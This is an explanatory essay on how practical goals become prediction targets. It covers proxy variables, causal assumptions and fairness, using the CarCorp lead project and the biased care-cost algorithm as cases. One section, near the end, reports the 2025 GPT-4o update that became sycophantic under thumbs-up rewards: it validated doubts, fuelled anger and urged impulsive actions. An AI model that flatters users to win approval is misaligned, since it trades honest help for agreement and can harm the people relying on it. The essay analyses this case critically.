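# Making AI Problem Framing Explicit: Causal Models, Affected Interests and Value Judgements in Problem Formulation

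## How a practical goal becomes a prediction problem

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A team collects past cases with recorded answers, a training program finds patterns that link each case's details to its answer, and the team uses the resulting model to estimate the answer in new cases. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. In the United States, hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, and courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again.

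These organisations started with practical goals. The bank wanted to lend profitably, and the hospital wanted to look after its sickest patients. Someone had to turn each goal into a prediction task, in which a model estimates the likely value of one variable from recorded facts about a person. This work is called *problem formulation*, and it includes choosing what to predict, for whom and from which data. It comes before training, and most later checks don't test it. For example, an engineer can measure how often a model predicts arrests correctly without asking whether arrests were the right thing to predict.

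A problem formulation rests on beliefs about what causes what, a view of whose interests count, and judgements about what is good or fair. Teams rarely write these down. A *problem statement* is the written record of them, and a project at a company that sold car-finance leads illustrates what it would have to capture.

### Constructs, proxies and target variables

Organisations cannot directly measure much of what they care about. Social scientists call something that must be inferred from what can be observed a *construct*. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness as examples. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that an analyst uses in place of the construct. Income can be a proxy for socioeconomic status, and many American school districts use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for teacher effectiveness.

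The *target variable* is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants in US courts, is supposed to measure the risk of reoffending, and its documentation equates reoffending with a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. The target, an arrest, is a proxy for the construct, reoffending. Target variables are very often proxies. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a data scientist who predicts what a patient's care will cost because no record shows how much care the patient needs. Proxies can also serve as a model's inputs, called *features*. The same quantity may be a feature in one version of a project and the target in the next, as happened in the car-finance case.

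### From keeping dealers to a score of 500

Guerdan and colleagues regard *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) as the most detailed account to date of how problem formulation happens in practice. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. All names in the account are pseudonyms. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

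DataVector owned CarCorp, a firm that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit and had either a low credit score, between 300 and 600, or hardly any credit history. Most of these people entered their details online, and the dealers then contacted them. The trade calls each record a *lead*.

CarCorp's income depended on dealers continuing to buy its leads. Its project manager, Brian, wanted to use data science to improve the quality of those leads because he believed that better leads would cause dealers to stay. This causal belief turned the goal of keeping dealers into the goal of improving lead quality.

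The teams then had to define quality. Some people thought that it depended on the applicant's salary, others that a lead was good if the dealer had the car that the applicant wanted. The whole business team could accept that a good lead brought the dealer business, and since these buyers needed credit, that depended on whether the dealer could get them financed. Dealers had different approval procedures, so a person whom one dealer turned away might get a loan through another. The teams therefore defined a good lead for a given dealer as one that this dealer could finance. This made the task one of matching leads to dealers. For each new lead, a model would predict which dealer was most likely to finance it, and CarCorp would send the lead there.

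To train such a model, CarCorp needed a record of the dealers' past decisions. It had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little incentive to do so. The data scientists concluded that they could not match leads to dealers with so little data on those decisions. They advised the business team to invest in collecting it, and the two teams kept looking for something they could predict with the data they already had.

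They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in whether such loans are approved. These data were also scarce. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act barred CarCorp from getting a person's exact score from a credit bureau without explicit consent, and applicants had no reason to give it, because CarCorp made no lending decisions. For about 10 per cent of leads, or some 100,000 people, CarCorp did have an approximate range, such as 476 to 525, supplied by some affiliates and third-party lending agencies. Adding this range as a feature improved the analysts' predictions of whether a lead would obtain finance. The business team then wondered whether machine learning could predict the range for the other 90 per cent, which ordinary statistical analysis had struggled to do, and so the credit score changed from an input to the prediction target.

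Affiliates sorted people into score ranges that did not line up. One might use 476–525 and 526–575, and another 451–500 and 501–550. Alex, the data scientist on the job, could not use overlapping ranges as classes for training. While he was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts offered a shortcut. Market analysis and some trade lore indicated that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. If only that threshold mattered, Alex could put 376–425 and 401–450 into the same class and ignore their overlap. The model now only had to predict whether each person's score exceeded 500.

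One range, 476–525, still straddled the threshold. Too many people fell into it for Alex to leave them out, and the project depended most on them, since a useful model had to find those just above the threshold. His models sorted them slightly better than chance. He added free data from the US tax authority on incomes and house affordability by postal district, but none of it helped. The team considered buying richer data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex could not tell whether the data would be useful without having them, and the description on the seller's website did not convince him. The project stopped two months later.

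There is some reason to think that the last formulation could not have worked well with any algorithm. Ron, a business analyst, explained the value of credit scores by describing two people of the same age, with the same income and the same housing payment, whose scores are wildly different. If such pairs are common, the score is useful because it carries information that the other fields lack, and a model that sees only the other fields cannot recover it. Write X for the recorded details of a lead and ŝ(X) for a score that a model predicts from them. Then

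P(financed | X, ŝ(X)) = P(financed | X),

so a predicted score tells an analyst nothing new if the analyst has X and plenty of examples of dealers' decisions. CarCorp did not have plenty of examples. For a company in that position a substitute target can make sense, because 100,000 records with score ranges may teach a model more about which details matter than a handful of dealers' decisions would. So the move was not a foolish one. It did require that X predict the score tolerably well in the neighbourhood of 500, and Ron's pairs are a reason to doubt that it could.

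Ron attributed the failure to the population. He said people have good credit for roughly one reason and bad credit for thousands, from gambling to divorce, and that few of those reasons appear in a lead. He thought a model could have distinguished a score of 750 from one of 450, but not different kinds of low score from each other. Passi and Barocas point out how much the question had changed by then. Brian had wanted leads that would keep dealers loyal, and Ron was explaining why nobody could classify people within one range of credit scores.

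The account documents the end of this chain better than its beginning. In field notes from 13 June 2017, Alex is already struggling with the 476–525 range, so the matching version dates from the first days of the fieldwork or earlier. The remarks about it that Passi and Barocas quote come from interviews in November, after the project had stopped. The account also covers a single project, which they chose because the work of formulation was so visible in it, although they report similar dynamics in several others at the company.

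Interviews elsewhere suggest that CarCorp was not unusual. Guerdan and colleagues asked fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, to describe past projects and work through a hypothetical one. In measurement textbooks, the analyst defines a construct, designs a measure and then collects the data, but the interviewees mostly had the data already. They tried a target that the data allowed, reconsidered, and tried another, weighing its validity against its simplicity, portability, resource requirements and predictability. Guerdan and colleagues call replacing one candidate target with another *swapping*, and they class the change of target at CarCorp as an instance. Some interviewees gave up on a project when they found no acceptable target. Fifteen people's accounts of their own work cannot show how common the pattern is, but they do show that it occurs well outside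 the trade in leads. None of the five criteria directly concerns the people about whom the model makes predictions, unless validity is meant to cover them.

### Two targets, two sets of values

CarCorp aimed to improve lead quality throughout, but the matching and threshold versions of the problem would have treated an applicant with a score of 480 very differently. Under matching, CarCorp sends each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it, so this applicant has a chance of getting financing unless CarCorp also sets a minimum probability that excludes the weakest leads. Under the threshold version, the applicant falls into the lower class, and CarCorp may never pass the details on to any dealer, even one who has financed people with such scores before.

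Matching is therefore the better design for someone who cares most about people's chances of getting a loan. But a matching model learns from the dealers' earlier decisions. If a dealer has turned applicants away out of prejudice, the model will send that dealer fewer people like them, and the prejudice will continue, now with a statistical basis. The threshold does not depend on whom a dealer has favoured in the past. It could bring a dealer applicants with scores above 500 whom the dealer would otherwise not have considered, so someone mainly concerned about bias in lending might prefer it.

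Passi and Barocas find it far from obvious which concern is more serious, but the argument for the threshold is weaker in this case. It works only if dealers change their habits when they see different applicants and credit scores do not carry similar biases of their own. The project stopped before anyone measured either. The exclusion of people with scores below 500 needs no such assumptions, because it follows from the definition of the target.

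Both versions also define success as getting a loan, whatever the interest rate. Neither would have recorded what happened to the borrower afterwards, so a loan that ended in repossession would have counted the same as one that helped someone get to work.

The team did not explicitly debate any of this. Passi and Barocas found that practical matters, such as which data existed, what more data would cost and what kind of task an algorithm could handle, shaped the formulation far more than anyone's moral commitments did. The consequence that people with scores below 500 would receive fewer offers came from a convenient way of tidying up overlapping ranges, and nobody at CarCorp seems to have decided that they deserved fewer.

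### How a target can disadvantage a group

The choice of target can also affect how a model treats women, racial minorities and other groups that the law protects from discrimination. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) examined how this happens in hiring, often without any intent to discriminate. Passi and Barocas draw on that work to identify three ways the target variable can lead to disparities between groups. An employer who wants "good" employees has to choose something measurable to stand for "good", perhaps sales figures. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, submitted to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, Barocas and Selbst (2015) stressed that reasonable people will disagree about the definition and that some definitions may disadvantage protected groups more than others.

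*The target may correlate with group membership.* An employer might define a good employee as one who stays a long time. Evolv, a company that sold software for estimating staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of who would leave. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, preferring short commutes can amount to preferring one race, so Evolv dropped the variable. An employer may still have sound reasons to want people who stay, so the target can be legitimate. It becomes hard to defend when another target would have served the business equally well with a smaller gap between groups. An employer could also deliberately choose a neutral-looking target because it tracks race or sex.

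*The records may be less accurate for some groups.* Arrests are the usual example, because they reflect where the police look as well as who offends. Suppose that 10 per cent of residents in each of two districts commit an offence in a year, and that the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates are then 5 and 2.5 per cent, and a model that reproduces the records perfectly will rate residents of the first district as twice as likely to offend. The model will also do well on held-out data, because those data contain the same error, so no accuracy figure that the team computes from these records will reveal it.

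*The target may be harder to predict for some groups with the features available.* Employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university, which is easy to check but is a weak indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation alone will overlook more of the capable people among them. More detailed data would help but costs money, and the testimony raises the question of whether that cost can justify less accurate assessment of already disadvantaged people.

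The distinction matters because the problems need different remedies. Better features may correct unequal prediction errors, but they don't help when arrests stand in for offending or when the target really is unevenly distributed. In the first case, the team needs a different record of offending or a different target. In the second, the question is whether the employer needs that quality at all. Passi and Barocas give no figures by group for CarCorp. Using a score above 500 as the target could in principle have raised all three problems, and a project that checked only its classifier's accuracy could not find out.

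### What the standard guidance leaves open

Companies have had written procedures for such projects for decades. The most widely adopted, by Passi and Barocas's account, is the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, or CRISP-DM. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues set it out in *CRISP-DM 1.0* (2000) for a consortium that included the carmaker DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS. It divides a project into six phases, from business understanding through work on the data and the model to deployment. The goal is turned into a prediction problem in the first phase, and the detailed user guide gives this step little more than a page. The analyst should "translate the business questions to data mining goals", name the type of problem, such as classification or prediction, and set a technical measure of success.

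Chapman and colleagues explain how to translate a business goal into a data-mining goal mostly through examples. In the main one, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the data-mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price. The example shows what a finished translation looks like, but not how to choose that target from a dozen others or tell whether the new question still serves the original goal. Passi and Barocas call the step "underspecified in the extreme". They add that practical guidance tends to treat problem formulation as something done at the start of a project, whereas at CarCorp it was still going on when Alex was fitting models.

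CRISP-DM deserves some credit on timing. Chapman and colleagues write that teams will always move back and forth between phases and suggest that it may be wise to redefine the problem. They also tell analysts to make implicit assumptions explicit, but their examples concern such things as the number of customers over 50 in the data and the price of a software tool. A team could follow that instruction conscientiously without ever writing down that it was taking the dealers' side.

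Technical training does not seem to fill the gap. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a class of 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm, the students formed small teams, chose a field such as lending or child welfare, and had half an hour to describe a predictive task and its possible harms. The finance team proposed to assess creditworthiness, a construct, but named no recorded variable to represent it. In the organ transplant team, some students described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ and others as predicting who *would* receive one at a given hospital. A model of who would receive an organ reproduces the hospital's current practice, whether or not that practice is good. The classroom exercise was a limited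 test because it was short and had no comparison group, and practitioners with more time might do better. Still, the same confusion between "should" and "would" made matching at CarCorp look like a neutral task.

### Stating what causes what

The catalogue example also contains a causal gap. A company that wants to *increase* sales needs to know how much a catalogue changes purchases, and a forecast of purchases does not show this.

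A *potential outcome* is the outcome a person would have under a given decision. If a company is deciding whether to send a customer a catalogue, Y(1) is the number of widgets the customer will buy next year if it does, and Y(0) is the number if it does not. One customer might buy ten either way, while another would buy three with the catalogue and none without it. A model that forecasts purchases puts the first customer at the top of the mailing list, although the catalogue would not change what that customer buys (Y(1) − Y(0) = 0). It would sell three more widgets to the second customer (Y(1) − Y(0) = 3). The company never sees both numbers for the same person, because it can only send the catalogue or not. Course notes from the University of Oxford (2024) therefore describe a causal effect as a difference in outcomes, or in their distribution, between experiments that one could run, even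 if only hypothetically.

A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables a team believes to influence which. The beliefs at CarCorp would give something like this:

credit score → dealer finances the lead → dealer earns money from CarCorp's leads → dealer renews

Ron described the chain when he said that a dealer who received only applicants it could not finance was likely to leave. Drawing the chain as a graph invites people to ask what is missing. For instance, the state of the local car market probably affects both how many leads a dealer converts and whether the dealer stays in business and renews. If it does, dealers who convert many leads would renew more often even if the leads had no influence on their loyalty. A correlation between conversions and renewals in CarCorp's records would therefore not show that better leads keep dealers from leaving.

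An *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, and a team should state it before choosing a method. For CarCorp, it might have been the share of current dealers who would renew within twelve months if CarCorp sent only leads with scores above 500, minus the share who would renew if it went on as before. With Y now standing for renewal (1 for yes, 0 for no), that is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over current dealers. This definition commits the team to a population, an outcome, a period and a comparison. Alex was estimating a different but also valid estimand, P(score > 500 | X), the probability that a person with recorded details X has a score above 500. Comparing the two shows how much the company was assuming when it hoped that predicting scores would help it retain dealers.

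Potential outcomes come from statistics and causal graphs from computer science. *Causal Reasoning*, a textbook aimed mainly at computer scientists, presents them as compatible, with different strengths and uses at different stages of an analysis. A development team can use potential outcomes to specify what it is comparing with what, and a graph to show the beliefs behind that comparison, so that a car dealer or a loan applicant could object to a particular arrow.

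### What a problem statement contains

A problem statement needs *causal claims*, which are the beliefs that connect the prediction with the goal. CarCorp's would have included the claims that dealers who receive more financeable leads are less likely to leave and that a score above 500 makes approval much more likely. Passi and Barocas mention no test of the first claim. The second came from market analysis and hearsay, and the decisions that a few dealers shared might have provided a rough check on it. Many projects go wrong in their causal claims. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the recurring shortcomings of decision systems that rely on prediction, and the first is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

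It also needs the *affected parties*, meaning everyone whose interests are at stake, whether or not they use the system. Every version of the project took account of the dealers, who could stop paying if the leads disappointed them. The applicants, who appear in the project as leads, had no comparable leverage over CarCorp. Those the model would have placed below 500 had the most to lose from the final formulation, and they would probably not have known that a model had classified them.

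And it needs the *value judgements*, the decisions about what is good, fair or owed to someone. At CarCorp these included the judgements that finance from a dealer is a good result and that the company may withhold an applicant from a dealer who might have said yes. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about what a construct means, which are about values, from disagreements about how to record an agreed meaning, which are about measurement. People should argue about values openly, because arguing within the mathematics shuts out those most likely to bear the consequences. Whether "quality" means value to the dealer or a fair chance for the applicant is a disagreement about values. Other disagreements about values are harder to spot, and finding them requires separate methods.

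A problem statement goes out of date quickly. One written at the start of CarCorp's project would have described matching, which nobody was building by the middle of June 2017. Passi and Barocas quote a 2017 white paper that Barocas co-authored, on how teams tend to make many formulation decisions early and fast, before anyone knows whether the project will succeed, and rarely return to them. The time to revise the statement is therefore when someone proposes predicting a credit score because the dealers' decisions are missing, before anyone has sorted the first applicant into "below 500".

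## Does the recorded variable measure what matters?

A team should first write down what causal process produces the recorded value of its target variable, and whether anything besides the construct affects it. A ruler gives a slightly different height each time, but if it isn't biased, the errors average out over repeated measurements. Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging won't remove this error, so ranking people by these heights would partly rank them by how much they exaggerate.

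Medical bills can mislead in the same way when a hospital uses them to judge how ill its patients are.

### Care costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. High predicted spending counted as great need.

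The researchers obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Because the researchers could link the scores to medical records, they could check whether a given score meant the same state of health in both groups. With R for the score, H for the patient's health in the year the score covers and E for an average, that requires

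E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory and clinic measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts spending correctly will therefore underestimate how ill people are if hospitals spend less on them than on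 equally ill patients.

To see how many places the bias affected, the researchers simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure is a benchmark that a better model can't be expected to reach, because the simulation uses illnesses recorded in the same year that the score is supposed to predict.

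Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so a head count would show them as over-represented. The shortfall appears only when someone compares their share of places with how ill they were.

### The missing arrow

In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) write that two causal inferences lay behind the choice of cost. The first was that special programmes for high-risk patients would reduce spending across the health system. The second was that people with more complex needs would already have spent more on care, whatever their background, and that nothing else affected their spending. Only the second is a claim about measurement, and the $1,801 gap contradicts it.

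As a causal graph, the belief about past spending is a single line:

health need → care received → recorded cost

The evidence calls for another arrow into the middle of it:

access to care → care received

"Access" here covers everything besides need that determines whether a patient gets treated. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, job and childcare demands, knowledge of when to see a doctor, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. They also mention a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which more of those with a Black doctor took up the preventive care the doctor recommended. Since race influences several of these factors in the United States, the graph also needs an arrow from race to access.

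Insurance claims alone would not have revealed the missing arrow. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that quite different causal graphs can produce the same data, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. They use this case as an example. If nobody has recorded access, the modeller should still state how it might affect costs and how ethnicity affects it. Obermeyer and colleagues could go further because they also had medical records, which provided separate evidence of illness.

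Some invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose that

cost = access × need,

that access is 1.0 in one group and 0.7 in another, and that a hospital offers a place to anyone whose cost reaches 8. Someone in the first group qualifies with a need of 8. Someone in the second has to reach 8 / 0.7, or about 11.4. Take two patients who both have a need of 10. One costs 10 and gets a place, while the other costs 7 and doesn't.

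The unfairness comes from the difference in access between the groups, not from low access itself. If access were 0.7 for everybody, the hospital could lower its cutoff to 5.6 and choose exactly the people it would have chosen with perfect access. A team therefore needs to check whether each extra arrow has the same strength for everyone.

### Why accuracy cannot settle it

A model that predicted every cost in this example perfectly would still turn the second patient away. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Oracle Test, which asks what would remain wrong if a model predicted its target perfectly, as one way to find faults in a target. A team can do this in an afternoon, without data and before training anything.

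Their framework explains why the exercise is necessary. Here, Y* is the construct, Y is the proxy in the records, and X is the information available about a person. A *measurement model* is an assumption about how the recorded data relate to Y*, and a *prediction model* estimates the resulting target from X. Every project has both. A team that trains on costs has adopted the measurement model Y* = Y, even if nobody realised it. Tests on held-out records check only the prediction model, because no record contains Y*.

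Guerdan and colleagues call a systematic gap between Y* and Y *outcome measurement error*, one of five sources of bias in their framework. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise when decisions affect the outcomes in the data. For instance, a court sees new arrests only among the defendants it released.

Researchers often skip the measurement step too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models, and 66 of them treated the proxy as the construct. If a doctor in such an experiment overrules the model, the researchers count that as a mistake whenever the model's prediction matches the proxy. A doctor who overruled the model because costs understate some patients' needs would therefore score worse.

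In an indirect check that Guerdan and colleagues call *outcome cross-validation*, a team trains a model on one proxy and tests how well it predicts other plausible ones. Obermeyer and colleagues' data show how this would have gone. They trained three models in the same way, one each for total costs, the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in a year. For the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest, the table gives the percentage of each outcome they accounted for and the percentage of them who were Black.

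| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

The model trained on total costs did respectably on the other outcomes, and Obermeyer and colleagues judged that all three models performed reasonably well. A team that looked only at the first three columns of figures could have kept total costs as the target and seen nothing wrong. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom one. Cross-validation therefore has to be done group by group, because otherwise it can lead a team to keep the target that caused the harm.

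### Eight questions for a proxy

Social scientists have long tested how well a proxy measures a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach adapted their methods for computational systems. A measurement is *reliable* if it is repeatable and *valid* if it is right. Jacobs and Wallach propose one test of reliability and seven of validity, which they treat as matters of degree. The right-hand column below shows each test applied to care costs, partly using their findings and partly extending them.

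| Test | Question | Care costs as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same while the construct does? | Costs could be steady and still understate need |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sicker people generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, and only that? | No, cost also reflects access |
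| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Other tools that predict cost would agree, but they share the fault |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up things it shouldn't? | Cost varies with race among equally ill patients |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Patients with equal scores differ in health |
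| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Poor patients who rarely reach a doctor may look healthy |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Healthier White patients get places ahead of sicker Black ones |

Some of these tests take little effort. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, calculated a claimant's monthly income from the wages paid during a month that started on the date they applied. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 if both paydays fell in the same assessment month. Jacobs and Wallach note that the developers could have caught this with a retest, by moving the start of the month and checking whether the calculated income changed.

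Other tests can reassure a team that ought to worry. Agreement with another measure is useful evidence only if somebody has validated that measure. Scores from COMPAS, the program that American courts use, would probably match those of other tools trained on arrests, and the match would hide the weakness they share. Many products similar to the care software also predicted costs. A professional body of actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used, including this one, by how accurately they did so.

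In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, the revealing test was of predictive validity, done separately for Black and White patients and against health records that the software had not used. Meeting both conditions is demanding. A company with only insurance claims would have had diagnosis codes, but no blood pressure readings or laboratory results to compare them with.

### Testing whether a score predicts the wrong thing

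The tests in the table leave a lot to judgement, such as how strongly a score may vary with race before it fails. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more *permissible proxies*, which are reasonable stand-ins for the construct, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the score must not predict instead. The test works as follows.

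1. For each outcome separately, the analyst converts the score into a probability, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For each person and each outcome, the analyst calculates a *loss*, a penalty for a poor prediction. A common choice is log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. With one permissible proxy, the analyst tests whether the loss tends to be higher on the impermissible proxy. With several, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible one tends to come out worst.
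4. If it does, the score passes. If not, the result is inconclusive, since the sample may simply be too small.

The test assumes that the score predicts the wrong thing at least as well as the right one unless the data show otherwise. Coston also corrects for running several tests at once, so that a developer can't keep trying models until one passes by luck.

Coston applied the test to law school data. A simple model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, because race was predicted better than any of the three proxies for 91 per cent of students. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

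The failures on race are weaker evidence than they look. In these data 93 per cent of students are White, so a model with no information about race can give every student a 93 per cent chance of being White and have an average log loss of only 0.25. The equivalent guess about whether a student's grades are above the median has a loss of 0.69. Coston converts scores into probabilities to make the losses comparable, but this does not remove the difference. A score that contained some information about grades and none about race would therefore still fail, unless it predicted grades almost perfectly. It would be fairer to compare how much the score improves on the uninformed guess for each outcome.

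There is better evidence against the simple model. It scores a randomly chosen White student above a randomly chosen non-White student 89 per cent of the time. It scores a random student with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades 63 per cent of the time. These figures do not depend on how many students are White, so the worry about race is justified for that model. The case is much less clear for the model trained to hide race, whose scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades.

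Coston also tested COMPAS, with a new arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. COMPAS did not pass the test for being under 25, and the advantage created by an uneven split again contributed to that result. It narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston cautions that a score can pass by predicting arrests better than it predicts race, even if arrests are a poor measure of crime.

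This test would not have been the right tool for the care-management software either. Black patients' scores averaged the 52nd percentile and White patients' the 50th, so the score was a very weak predictor of a patient's race. The problem was that the same score meant different things for the two groups. A team worried about this should compare people with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

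### When the replacement has the same fault

After the study, the software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758, without any change to the inputs or the training method.

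It's fair to object that diagnosed illness depends on access too. A condition enters the records only if the patient sees someone who looks for it:

health need → contact with a doctor → recorded diagnosis

Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so their illnesses had fewer chances to be recorded. Blood tests have the same problem, because somebody has to order them. The 84 per cent reduction is in recorded conditions, which the new target was partly built to predict, so it doesn't measure how well the new score works for people with undiagnosed illnesses.

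This objection weakens the original finding less. If doctors had missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap at equal scores would be wider than 26.3 per cent. The direction of the error isn't certain, since Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which also lead to diagnoses. But missed illness is unlikely to explain why Black patients had more recorded illness.

The replacement target may still have some of the same fault. Suppose the invented hospital now selects on diagnosed illness, with the cutoff still at 8, and doctors record all of the need in the first group but 90 per cent of it in the second. Someone in the second group then qualifies with a need of 8 / 0.9, or about 8.9. This is still unequal, but far better than the 11.4 required when the hospital selected on cost. Diagnoses would be as bad a proxy as cost only if doctors recorded as little as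 70 per cent of the second group's need. A *sensitivity analysis* like this works out how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion changes. It lets a team choose between proxies while acknowledging that each is flawed.

In a problem statement, the hospital's entry might read:

Diagnosed illness is a proxy for health need, but it also depends on how often a patient sees a doctor, and Black patients make fewer outpatient visits. The records do not include undiagnosed illness. Diagnosed illness is a better target than cost as long as doctors record more than 70 per cent of the need among patients with poor access.

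Someone who runs a clinic in a poor district could dispute the last sentence. The hospital could also check it by offering the same health screening to a random sample of patients, whether or not they had recently seen a doctor.

### User approval as a proxy for helpfulness

AI assistants raise the same measurement problem, with a complication. Their developers want helpful answers, but helpfulness is a construct, and what users leave behind is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People may approve of an answer because it helped them, or because it flattered them or took their side:

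helpfulness → approval ← agreement and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

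The checks before release did little to stop the sycophantic update. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures can give false comfort when both share a flaw. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Their judgement came closer to the construct, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it.

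OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. The mechanism is still plausible, and in one respect the problem is worse than in the hospital case. A model trained on approval can change its own answers to get more of it, whereas software that predicts costs does not become more accurate by changing what patients spend. If flattery earns approval more easily than help does, training will push the model towards flattery. A weak link between the recorded variable and what matters, which would cause a modest error in a prediction, can then come to dominate the model's behaviour.

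OpenAI has since made sycophancy tests part of its release process and said it would block a release over such behaviour even when the user figures look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help where people come to regret advice they enjoyed at the time, but it will not help with a user who stays satisfied because the assistant keeps agreeing.

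## What is the prediction supposed to change?

Even when a target measures the right thing, the prediction does good only if someone acts on it and the action works. The hospital software, for instance, also rested on the belief that extra care for high-risk patients would reduce spending. No test of the target variable can check that belief, because it concerns the programme's effect on patients.

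Some decisions need no such belief. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare taking an umbrella to work with paying for a rain dance during a drought. An umbrella does not affect the weather, so a forecast is enough. Nobody should pay for a rain dance without knowing whether dancing causes rain. With a for the action, Y for the outcome and V for the payoff, the value of doing a little more of a is

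dV/da = ∂V/∂a + (∂V/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The term ∂V/∂a is the action's value at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂a is the action's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. ∂Y/∂a is zero for the umbrella, while ∂V/∂a is zero for the rain dance because the dance has no value apart from the rain.

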